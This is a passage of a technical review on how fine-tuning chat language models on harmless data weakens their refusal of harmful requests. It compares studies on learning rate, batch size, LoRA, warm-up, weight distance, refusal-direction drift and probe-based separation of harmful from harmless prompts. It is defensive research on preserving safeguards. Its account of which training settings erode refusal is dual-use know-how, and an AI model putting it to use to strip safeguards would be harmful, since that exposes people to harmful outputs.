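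For a reduced learning rate, they report in the text a fall from 15.56 to 8.56 per cent, with MT-Bench around 3.9. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the fall came from lowering the learning rate or occurred over successive epochs at the lower rate. If it came from lowering the rate, that change (together with the extra epochs) lowered the figure by about 7 points, compared with 11.3 for the full set of changes. If it occurred over successive epochs, the figures don't measure the effect of the learning rate.

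The extra epochs complicate both interpretations, since longer training can itself change refusal. Qi and colleagues measured full compliance of 16.1, 16.7 and 13.0 per cent after one, three and five epochs of training on Alpaca, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harmfulness fall in later epochs for most of their models. Fraser and colleagues point out that other researchers found the opposite trend. A run with a low learning rate and more epochs might therefore look safer partly because it ran longer.

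Kim and colleagues' results at 5×10⁻⁵ give good reason to doubt that explanation. At that rate, harmful compliance rose early and stayed high however long they trained, so the lower learning rate was probably the main reason compliance was lower in the low-rate runs. A cleaner test would be to train every run for several epochs, save the model after each epoch, and compare the saved models that reached the same accuracy.

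### The cost on harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues also ran the default and tuned recipes on Qwen and Phi, and ran a wider range of tests on all three models. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests inside elaborate framing and harmless prompts in a similar style. All the models in this table trained on Dolly. Lower is better in the first two score columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Model | Settings | AdvBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmless |
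|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Default | 16.0 | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | Tuned | 4.6 | 48.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Default | 63.5 | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Tuned | 13.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3 3B | Default | 49.0 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| Phi-3 3B | Tuned | 18.3 | 65.7 | 77.6 |

On AdvBench, the tuned settings improved Qwen and Phi much more than Llama. After default training, Qwen answered almost two thirds of plainly harmful instructions, and the tuned settings cut that by 50 percentage points. The Qwen and Phi results matter because Llama-2 is an old model that refuses often, and a result that held only for Llama-2 would be of limited use.

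But all three tuned models also did worse on harmless prompts, by 5 to 9 points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 210 prompts. At that size, Llama's and Phi's drops are each about 1.4 times their standard error, which isn't convincing alone, while Qwen's is about 2.4 times. The average drop across the three models, 6.5 points, is about three times its standard error if the three results are independent, so the decline is probably real.

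Some of the apparent gain in safety may then be a general increase in refusing. The better comparison is within WildJailbreak, where the harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other. There Llama answered harmful requests 8.7 percentage points less often and scored 5.7 points lower on harmless ones. The drops were 16.4 and 8.6 points for Qwen, and 14.3 and 5.2 for Phi. The tuned models do distinguish between harmful and harmless requests, but by much less than one would conclude from comparing a 9-point drop on harmless prompts with a 50-point drop on AdvBench. That comparison is weaker because AdvBench requests are blunt and the harmless prompts are complicated.

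A judge model graded the answers to harmless prompts, so a lower score could also mean worse answers. That seems less likely, because all three tuned models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the drawback and use it to argue for their own method, which averages the model's weights during training.

Choosing the best of many runs tends to overstate how well it performs, so the other safety tests are a useful check. On SafetyInstruct, a separate set of harmful instructions, Llama's harmful compliance fell from 8.6 to 5.0 per cent, Qwen's from 30.6 to 6.2 and Phi's from 14.9 to 2.0. On RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model continues a text in a toxic way, Llama got slightly worse, from 5.7 to 6.4. The improvement was broad for Qwen and Phi but less consistent for Llama.

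### Sweeps with a measurable task

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured accuracy on the task the model was learning, which the MT-Bench comparison does not. They studied forgetting in general and tracked refusal as one of the abilities that might be lost. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, on choosing the right software tool for a request, and on questions from the American bar exam. For each task they tried seven learning rates, from 5×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and three batch sizes, with three seeds, two epochs and a cosine schedule.

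They also reran experiments in which other researchers had found severe forgetting, and looked for gentler settings with which the model learned as much. The table shows the pairs they compared, with changes given in percentage points from the aligned model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| Model and new task | Learning rate, batch size | Change on the new task | Average change on older abilities |
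|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tool use | 1×10⁻⁵, 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| | 5×10⁻⁵, 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 1×10⁻⁵, 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| | 5×10⁻⁵, 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 5×10⁻⁶, 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| | 5×10⁻⁵, 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 2×10⁻⁵, 16 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| | 1×10⁻⁴, 128 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 2×10⁻⁵, 16 | +24.6 | −3.9 |
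| | 1×10⁻⁴, 128 | +26.3 | −20.8 |

In the tool-use pair, the two learning rates differed in accuracy by one question out of 97, but the model trained at the higher rate lost nine more points on abilities it already had. On MMLU, the higher rate did worse in both cases.

Batch size changes with the learning rate in every pair, but it can't easily explain the result. In both MMLU pairs, the high-rate run took an eighth as many steps at five times the learning rate. Its weights could therefore move only about 60 per cent as far in total, yet it showed far more forgetting. In Qi and colleagues' table, too, a few large steps did more damage than many small ones.

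Results conflict on small batches at a low learning rate. Joshi and colleagues found that models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned the new task about as well as those trained with larger batches, or better, and forgot no more. Qi and colleagues' model complied more often at batch size 16 than at 128 even at the lower rate, and Kim and colleagues recommend larger batches. The models and measures differ, so refusal in Llama-2 may be more sensitive to the extra steps that come with smaller batches.

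The table is less informative about refusal than it looks. The tool-use average includes no refusal test. Each Llama average covers five tests, two of which involve harmful requests (WildJailbreak and the refusal test WildGuardTest), so a 33-point fall in the average doesn't show how far those two fell. In the main sweep on Qwen, Joshi and colleagues group the same two tests with instruction following, code and mathematics, because all five require written answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, this group lost between 20 and 49 points, depending on the task and training method, and the multiple-choice tests lost between 3 and 8.

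They give separate refusal scores for the settings with the best balance of learning and forgetting. The aligned Qwen model scored 77.2 on WildGuardTest before fine-tuning. It scored 75.1 after fine-tuning on chemistry at 3×10⁻⁵, 73.8 after tool use at 2×10⁻⁵ and 65.2 after the bar exam at 5×10⁻⁵. The largest drop came at the highest rate, but the tasks differ too, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the learning rate either.

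Most of the older abilities also rose and fell together across the runs. This looks like general forgetting, in which a learning rate that damages refusal also damages the ability to write working code. Anyone choosing a learning rate can therefore use a few varied tests to detect it. Joshi and colleagues picked the same settings using only MMLU, a mathematics test and WildGuardTest as they did using all nine of their measures. The training loss looked much the same whether or not a model forgot badly, so it couldn't be used to detect the problem.

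### When a lower rate costs accuracy

A lower learning rate reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In chemistry, choosing the settings by accuracy alone gained another 2.2 points but lost another 7.1 points of older ability, which most developers would probably not accept. On the bar exam, the settings with the best balance gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, but when Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of no more than 2 points, the best gain was 7.3. A developer who needs the legal knowledge therefore has to choose between a much larger gain and a smaller loss of older ability.

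Training for longer didn't remove the problem. In chemistry, a third epoch at a low learning rate helped a little, but didn't match the best results from two epochs at a higher rate. This weakens the assumption behind Kim and colleagues' extra epochs, at least for tasks scored by counting correct answers.

Joshi and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues' *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2026) with showing that smaller learning rates can reduce the loss of general ability at comparable performance on the new task. But in one case in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), the lower rate led to a larger drop in IFEval score at about equal reasoning accuracy. One epoch of reasoning data at 5×10⁻⁵ raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 77.8 to 90.5 per cent on a reasoning test close to the training data, while its IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 54.3. Two epochs at 1×10⁻⁵ raised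 the reasoning score to 88.9, but IFEval fell to 41.6.

This model had only been pre-trained, so the result is weak evidence about refusals that a developer has trained in. It does show that a lower learning rate isn't always safer. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from sweeps on several models, with two seeds for each condition in the main sweep. Sensitivity to the learning rate depended on the model and the new task, and the sweeps did not establish a rate that is safe for every model and task.

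### LoRA and newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from full fine-tuning. For LoRA, the widest comparison is by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*. They trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. Each run lasted one epoch, with a learning rate of either 2×10⁻⁵ or 2×10⁻⁴. The higher rate substantially increased harmful compliance in all three models and on most tasks. It also improved accuracy on most tasks.

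Zhang and colleagues conclude that people who choose the learning rate for accuracy may weaken refusal without meaning to. That seems right, but it describes a trade-off rather than a divergence, because the models trained at the higher rate had usually learned more. The lower rate is also about a tenth of the usual value for LoRA, so those runs may have been undertrained. The two rates differ tenfold and the experiment tested none between them, so it can't show whether a middle rate would have kept most of the accuracy and most of the refusals.

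The starting model also mattered. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral complied with 65.5 per cent of one set of harmful requests, compared with 12.75 per cent for Llama and 9.5 per cent for Qwen. Fine-tuning made Mistral comply substantially more often, even at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found little danger in task-specific fine-tuning because they used models with strong safeguards and low learning rates.

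Llama Guard 3 scored the replies, and three of the seven tasks are multiple choice, so misclassified one-letter replies may have inflated some of the figures. The mathematics and code results are less likely to be affected because those tasks call for longer answers.

The learning rate may also explain why two teams disagree about whether LoRA protects refusal. Kim and colleagues measured harmful compliance on Dolly at 3.7 per cent with LoRA and 16.0 per cent with their default full fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to LoRA's limits on weight changes. Qi and colleagues found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on Alpaca, with full compliance of 25.2 per cent against 16.1 per cent. But they used a batch size of 16 for LoRA and 128 for full fine-tuning. With a batch size of 16, full fine-tuning gave 23.6 per cent, close to LoRA's rate.

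Their LoRA rate was 10⁻⁴, five times their rate for full fine-tuning. If Kim and colleagues kept their default of 2×10⁻⁵ for LoRA, their adapter took much smaller steps than usual, and that alone might have preserved the refusals. Kim and colleagues' LoRA model also scored 73.3 on the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, below the 80.5 of default full fine-tuning, a weakness it shared with the tuned models.

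Smaller learning rates also weakened refusal less in a more recent model, Qwen3-8B. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports fine-tuning it on subsets of Dolly grouped by how much they were likely to weaken refusal. At 1×10⁻⁵, even the riskiest subset led to harmful compliance of only 13.9 per cent, well below the results at higher rates. But the comparison covers only harmful compliance, so it does not show how much the model had learned at 1×10⁻⁵.

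## Why a step that spares accuracy can weaken refusal

The loss on harmless data has no term for refusal, so training corrects the model's mistakes on the new task but not changes in refusal. If a large step harms both accuracy and refusal, later steps can restore accuracy but leave refusal weakened.

A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how a higher learning rate could weaken refusal without reducing accuracy. The first number, $u$, determines performance on the new task, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$, and the second, $v$, affects only refusal. On average the loss has no slope in $v$, but each batch moves $v$ up or down at random by an amount equal to the learning rate. Training starts at $u=1$ and $v=0$ and runs for 500 steps of plain gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.02, $u$ shrinks to about 0.00004 and $v$ typically ends about $0.02\sqrt{500} \approx 0.45$ from its start.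 At a rate of 0.1, $u$ is also practically zero, so the model learns the task equally well, but $v$ typically ends about 2.2 from its start. If the model stops refusing once $v$ has moved by more than 1, about 65 per cent of runs at the higher rate lose refusal, compared with 2.5 per cent at the lower rate.

Real weights don't divide so neatly, and researchers disagree about what $v$ corresponds to in a language model. It could be the total distance the weights have moved, or something more specific inside the model.

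### How far the weights move

The simplest explanation is that larger steps take the weights further from the aligned model, and refusal persists only in a region around it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this region the safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They shifted the weights of four chat models, including Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, by increasing amounts in random directions. At each point they measured harmful compliance by keyword matching on 80 AdvBench prompts. They scaled the shift to each layer, so a shift of 0.1 changes every layer by a tenth of the overall size of its weights.

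*AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition. Let $\theta$ be the aligned weights, $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$ two random directions, and $S$ the harmful compliance. The basin is the set of pushes that keep compliance below a chosen threshold, within limits $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$:

$$\mathcal{B} = \{(\alpha,\beta) : S(\theta+\alpha\hat d_1+\beta\hat d_2)\le S_{\text{threshold}},\ |\alpha|\le\epsilon_1,\ |\beta|\le\epsilon_2\}$$

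In all four models, compliance hardly changed when the weights moved a short distance from the aligned model, then rose abruptly as they moved further. Accuracy on MMLU questions was highest at the aligned model and fell gradually with distance. A small move therefore lowered accuracy somewhat and barely affected refusal, but near the edge of the basin, moving slightly further could remove most of the refusals with little change in accuracy. Peng and colleagues also tracked Llama-2 as it left the basin during fine-tuning, but they used harmful examples, which directly train the model not to refuse.

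Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured both harmful compliance and MT-Bench scores. Refusal disappeared at a noise standard deviation of 0.004, while MT-Bench scores declined slowly and fell far only with more noise. In Llama-2, the loss also rose more steeply around the aligned weights for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. They conclude that refusal occupies a narrower region of weight space than general usefulness.

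They then compared fine-tuned models and found that those whose weights had changed more complied with harmful requests more often. They plotted this relationship but gave no correlation coefficient. The result is also hard to interpret, because a higher learning rate makes each step longer and usually increases how far the weights move in total.

A more direct test was to average the fine-tuned weights equally with the original ones, which moves the model halfway back along a straight line. This appears to have brought harmful compliance below 3 per cent while keeping usefulness fairly steady. But when Kim and colleagues instead penalised large weight changes during training, compliance fell only from 15.96 to 14.42 per cent on Dolly and stayed at 18.46 per cent on Alpaca. MT-Bench scores also dropped, by 0.65 and 0.85. The penalty may have been too weak to keep the weights close to the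 originals, but distance alone does not easily explain the result.

Distance could still explain why the high-rate MMLU runs by Joshi and colleagues forgot far more, even though their summed learning rates put a lower limit on how far the weights could move. A weight reaches that limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign. If the sign flips at random, a weight typically ends about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ from its start after $T$ steps, not $\eta T$. With five times the learning rate and an eighth as many steps, the high-rate runs would then move a weight $5/\sqrt{8}$, or about 1.8, times as far.

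In Qi and colleagues' comparison, the high-rate run used 2.5 times the learning rate and an eighth of the steps, so the same estimate puts its distance at about 0.9 times the other run's. Its larger, less noisy batches would have increased that distance, so distance may still explain both results.

### Why random noise is a poor stand-in for training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights differently from random noise. Peng and colleagues point out that the path of a fine-tuning run lies in a very small part of the space of possible weights, which a random push almost entirely misses. In a model with seven billion weights, two random directions are practically at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.00001. Each training step also lowers the loss on the new data, whereas noise has no tendency to improve anything. A noise test can therefore show how robust the old abilities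 are, but not how a model gains accuracy on a new task while losing refusal.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that changes of equal size to a model's weights do different amounts of damage depending on their direction. They moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in random directions and in the direction that one epoch of training on Alpaca had taken them. The model's abilities broke down sooner and more sharply in the Alpaca direction. Even a very small change broke them down when the direction was chosen to do as much damage as possible. Testing a model with random noise can therefore make a training run that changes the weights by the same amount look safer than it is.

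Chen and colleagues also found exceptions to the idea that refusal has the smaller basin. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, refusal survived about as much random noise as general knowledge did, and coding ability declined first. Only their Mistral model had a clearly smaller basin for refusal. For Qwen, they estimate with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave its AdvBench score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. This noise level is two and a half times the one at which Kim and colleagues saw refusal disappear. The models and usefulness tests differ, so the relative width of the refusal basin may depend on the model and on the ability it is compared with.

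Even so, Chen and colleagues argue that resistance to noise limits the damage that fine-tuning can do. They prove that if one averages a model's score over noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, fine-tuning can lower that average by at most

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}$$

The theorem is correct, but it guarantees little at realistic distances. With the paper's example of $\sigma=0.003$ and a starting score of 0.9, it guarantees nothing once the weights have moved a total distance of about 0.007. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion weights, a single AdamW step that moves each weight by 2×10⁻⁵ covers a total distance of $2\times10^{-5}\sqrt{7.6\times10^{9}}\approx 1.7$, about 250 times that limit.

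Distance also can't explain why the data matter so much. The two runs in the bank-robbery case differed only in their data, and just one of them weakened refusal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might start answering harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because the distinction no longer leads it to refuse. Cao and colleagues tested both possibilities in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most versions were trained with LoRA, and 18 with full fine-tuning.

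They looked at the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. On each aligned model they trained probes, simple linear classifiers that use a hidden state to predict whether a request is harmful. They used 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests for training and another 288 of each for testing. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models, to test whether the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was still in the same place in the hidden state. Newly trained probes might have found it even if it had moved.

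They placed the probes at two positions. The first was the last token of the request, where the model has processed everything the user wrote. The second was the last of the few formatting tokens that a chat system adds after the request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. At that position, the model computes the first token of its answer.

For each position they measured how far apart the harmful and harmless requests were:

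$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score, harmful} - \text{mean score, harmless}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The ratio of the fine-tuned model's $d'$ to the aligned model's measures how much of the original separation remains. At the end of the request, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests, yet the frozen probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as it had before fine-tuning.

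Just before the answer, models that still refused kept a median of 0.87 of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, while models with weakened refusal kept 0.38. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and harmless requests had stayed where they were. At the aligned model's threshold, the probe missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3 per cent at the end of the request.

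The request about robbing a bank shows the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the request measured 1.02 just before the answer when the model had not yet been fine-tuned. It measured 0.52 after training on Alpaca and 1.01 after training on mathematics.

Across all the models, harmful compliance rose more where less separation remained before the answer, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Within a single model, the requests it answered had also moved further than those it still refused. Some change at this position is normal, since every answer in the training data starts there. To check for this, Cao and colleagues trained another probe to tell long requests from short ones. It also lost separation there, keeping 0.58 where refusal had weakened and 0.72 where it had not, a much smaller difference than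 the first probe showed.

They also followed one LoRA run for each model and dataset. The table shows medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal.

| Step | Separation left at end of request | Separation left just before answer | Rise in harmful compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 25 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 18 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 20 |
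| 200 | 1.02 | 0.45 | 22 |

(The final separation is 0.45 here and 0.38 above because the table covers only one seed and leaves out full fine-tuning.)

After 25 steps, the separation before the answer had fallen by 0.50 of its eventual 0.55, but compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. One possible reason is that refusal has a threshold. A request could move most of the way towards the harmless side and still be refused, and a small further change could then make the model comply.

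### What this means for forgetting

The separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, did not shrink as compliance rose. It should have shrunk if the model had simply forgotten what harmful requests look like, so this is strong evidence against simple forgetting. It points to the later step in which the model turns that information into a refusal. Harmless requests barely moved on the probe's scale, which helps explain how accuracy can survive, because the training data contain only harmless requests.

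This doesn't necessarily conflict with the broad decline that Joshi and colleagues found at high learning rates, which was much larger for written answers than for multiple-choice ones. A model could keep most of its knowledge and still change how it starts and writes its answers. Nobody has yet used frozen probes to test whether the lost coding and mathematics skills follow the same pattern.

The harmful and harmless requests used in the probe tests came from different collections, which made them easier to separate. On requests from collections not used to train the probes, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 before the answer. The contrast between the two positions remains, though the first figure is no longer close to 1. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use, and Cao and colleagues make no claim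 about cause.

### Drift of the refusal direction

Limiting the internal change during training and checking whether the model still refuses would give stronger evidence about cause. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Earlier experiments had shown that strengthening hidden states along this direction makes a model refuse.

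Researchers trained Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples, using LoRA for ten epochs. At several points they recalculated the refusal direction and compared it with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for an unchanged direction and 0 for one at right angles. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. It drifted strongly in the layers near the output in every model, although in Qwen it changed most in the middle layers.

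Du and colleagues suggest that the early drift is sharp because the loss starts high and produces large updates. If they used AdamW, large gradients alone wouldn't produce large updates, but early gradients that keep pointing the same way could.

They then added a loss penalty that discouraged changes in how far the hidden state at each token of the training answers extended along the original refusal direction. One version kept a light penalty throughout the run. Another started with extra epochs under a strong penalty, then trained without one. They call this opening phase a warm-up, but the learning rate does not rise during it. In the table, accuracy is the share of 500 reasoning questions answered correctly, and compliance is an average over six sets of harmful prompts, scored by keyword matching.

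| Model | Measure (%) | No penalty | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| | Compliance | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | 76.6 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| | Compliance | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | Accuracy | 75.0 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| | Compliance | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

Accuracy changed by less than a point, while compliance fell by between 9 and 41 points. No spread across seeds is reported, so the 9-point fall for Llama-3 under the light penalty could be noise, but most of the other falls are probably too large to be. The penalty also reduced the drift. This is the best evidence so far that a model can avoid much of the damage to refusal and still learn a task equally well.

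This result doesn't quite prove that the refusal direction is responsible, because the penalty applies to every layer and every answer token and may have limited other changes too. Testing an equally strong penalty on a random direction would help rule that out. A strong penalty throughout the run also reduced the gain in accuracy, which suggests that the changes needed for the task partly overlap with those that weaken refusal.

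Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measure that overlap. They represent refusal by several directions instead of one, and calculate what share of a training update to the hidden state $h$ lies within them:

$$\text{interference} = \frac{\lVert \Delta h_{\text{refusal}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta h\rVert}, \qquad \Delta h \approx -\eta\,\nabla_h \mathcal{L}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose during training, the refusal directions drifted from their original position, and harmful compliance increased. But the main experiment used harmful training examples, so it is weak evidence about training on harmless ones. The share also can't be used to detect a direct effect of the learning rate $\eta$, because doubling $\eta$ doubles both the movement that affects refusal and the movement that doesn't, leaving the share unchanged. Something else must explain why refusal weakens while accuracy stays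 the same, such as a threshold for refusal or later steps that correct only errors on the task.

### Which of these studies varied the learning rate

Only Kim and colleagues compared learning rates, and their noise test involved no training at all.

| Study | Learning rates compared | Training data | Evidence about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | None | Harmful, or harmful mixed with safe examples | Random pushes and the path of training |
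| Chen and colleagues | None | Mainly Alpaca for the comparison above | Pushes of equal length in different directions |
| Kim and colleagues | Several | Harmless instructions | Noise, weight distance and averaging |
| Cao and colleagues | None; one fixed rate per method | Harmless instructions and tasks | Frozen probes |
| Du and colleagues | None; 2×10⁻⁴ throughout | Reasoning problems and Alpaca | Drift and a penalty against it |
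| Asif and Amiri | None in the main experiment | Harmful examples | Drift and interference |

The link from a higher learning rate to these internal changes is therefore still an inference. To test it, researchers could train the same model on the same data at several rates, pick saved models with equal accuracy, and record the distance moved and the separation just before the answer. If distance is the cause, models that have moved equally far should refuse about equally often, whatever their learning rate. If they don't, but the separation still predicts which models refuse, the cause more likely lies in the step from recognising harm to refusing.

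## Warm-up: what the first steps do to refusal

In the LoRA runs that Cao and colleagues followed, most of the drop in the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless requests had happened by step 25. Warm-up makes the first updates of a run smaller, so it might protect refusal when training damages it most. Developers normally use warm-up to keep training stable.

### Why training starts slowly

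On AdamW's first step, its running averages contain a single batch, so a weight moves by the full learning rate even if its gradient is pure noise. Later the noise partly cancels. If a weight's gradient is random, with no consistent sign, the typical step, as a fraction of the learning rate, settles at

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

which is about 0.23 for the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The first step therefore moves such a weight more than four times as far as a typical later step at the same learning rate. One popular explanation of warm-up is that it keeps the rate low until the averages have seen enough batches to be reliable.

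Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, disagree that this is the main reason. They trained several kinds of network on images and text, and varied the length of the warm-up separately from the peak learning rate. Warm-up's main benefit, by far, was that the network could tolerate a higher peak. At a fixed peak, a longer warm-up added little. They attribute the need for warm-up more to curvature than to noise. Early in training, the loss can curve so sharply that a full-size step overshoots, even when large batches make the gradients accurate.

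Overshooting doesn't always ruin a run. The learning rate climbs until it crosses the stability limit, and the loss jumps. The jump carries the weights to a flatter region, where the same rate is safe, and the loss comes down again. During a gradual warm-up the rate only just crosses the limit each time, so the jumps stay small. For Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, the limit applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each weight. Training becomes unstable when that curvature exceeds

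$$\frac{2+2\beta_1}{\eta\,(1-\beta_1)}$$

or $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) assume that the curvature of the loss at any point is at most a constant plus a multiple of how far the loss is above its minimum, and they show that common networks satisfy this early in training. Curvature can therefore be high when the loss is high, so the learning rate should start low and can rise as the loss falls. They prove that a schedule built this way converges faster than a fixed rate.

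It is less clear how much of this applies to fine-tuning. Kalra and Barkeshli trained networks from random weights and found that standard transformers, the type of network behind language models, start in fairly flat regions and may gain little from warm-up. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, but AdamW's averages still begin at zero, and the loss can still be high wherever the new answers differ from what the model would usually write. For a chat model, this is often in the first few words.

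### The first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions from Qi's 2023 learning-rate comparison. The model began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's chat model Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began 96.7 per cent of its answers with "I am unable".

These openings largely decide what follows. The pre-trained Llama-2, before Meta taught it to refuse, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made it start each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. They also found that, on harmful answers, the chat model's predictions differed most from the pre-trained model's over the first few tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen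 and colleagues) likewise describes safety training as changing mainly the early positions.

Harmless training data can also produce the largest gradients at these positions. A chat model gives a high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the responses in a dataset of database queries begin with the query itself. The model therefore assigns the correct first token a low probability. For a token with probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token has size $1-p$, which is 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01 and 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9. Qi and colleagues found much larger gradients on the first few tokens than on later ones in two harmless datasets, Samsum (summaries of chat conversations) and SQL Create Context (questions to turn into database queries).

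They suggest that these large gradients cause large updates, which change how the model opens its answers, including refusals. AdamW complicates this explanation because it cancels out the scale of the gradients. But the first-token gradients probably also point in similar directions, since almost every example in the dataset pushes the model to start with the content instead of its conversational opening. AdamW takes its largest sustained steps when the gradient keeps its sign, so the early updates would still be close to full size and would mostly train the model to start with the content, which for a harmful request means complying.

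An experiment by Fraser and colleagues fits this account. They fine-tuned models on questions from Dolly and Alpaca, once with the human-written answers and once with answers the model itself had generated. Models trained on self-generated answers complied with harmful requests much less often on both datasets. On Dolly, the model was slightly safer after one epoch, but ended slightly less safe than it started. Further training evidently does little harm when the model would have given the answers anyway. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the opening words, because self-generated answers resemble the model's usual output throughout.

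### After ten steps

Qi and colleagues then measured how early the damage occurs. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 1.5 per cent of the harmful instructions before fine-tuning. The table shows the rate after ten steps and at the end of a run of more than 600 steps.

| Training data | Before | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 1.5 | 22.1 | 25.5 |
| SQL Create Context | 1.5 | 13.6 | 14.9 |

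Within ten steps, 86 per cent of the total rise had happened on Samsum and 90 per cent on SQL. The batch size was 64, so ten steps covered only 640 examples.

Compliance rose more slowly in the runs that Cao and colleagues tracked. After 25 steps it had risen 9 points, out of an eventual 22. Those runs began with a six-step warm-up, but they also used LoRA, which changes the model slowly at first because its matrix $B$ starts at zero. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of warm-up from that of LoRA.

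### What ten steps of warm-up changed

The most direct evidence on warm-up is a comparison in the appendix of the same paper. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat for three epochs at a peak learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, with either no warm-up or a linear warm-up over the first ten steps. GPT-4 scored the answers to the harmful instructions for harmfulness, and only answers with the highest score counted as compliance. For GSM8K, the task score is the share of correct answers. For the other two datasets, it is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer.

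| Training data | Compliance, no warm-up | Compliance, warm-up | Task score before fine-tuning | Task score, no warm-up | Task score, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.3 | 14.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.9 | 25.5 | 41.7 | 41.6 |

On Samsum, warm-up cut the number of harmful instructions that the model answered from about 77 to about 13, and on SQL from about 51 to 11. The task scores barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effect. Of the experiments so far, this is the clearest case of refusal changing much more than accuracy, because the two runs differ only in warm-up and the model had a new task to learn.

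On GSM8K there was little damage to prevent. Refusal survived almost intact without warm-up, for reasons the experiment doesn't reveal. (Qi and colleagues plotted first-token gradients for the other two datasets only.)

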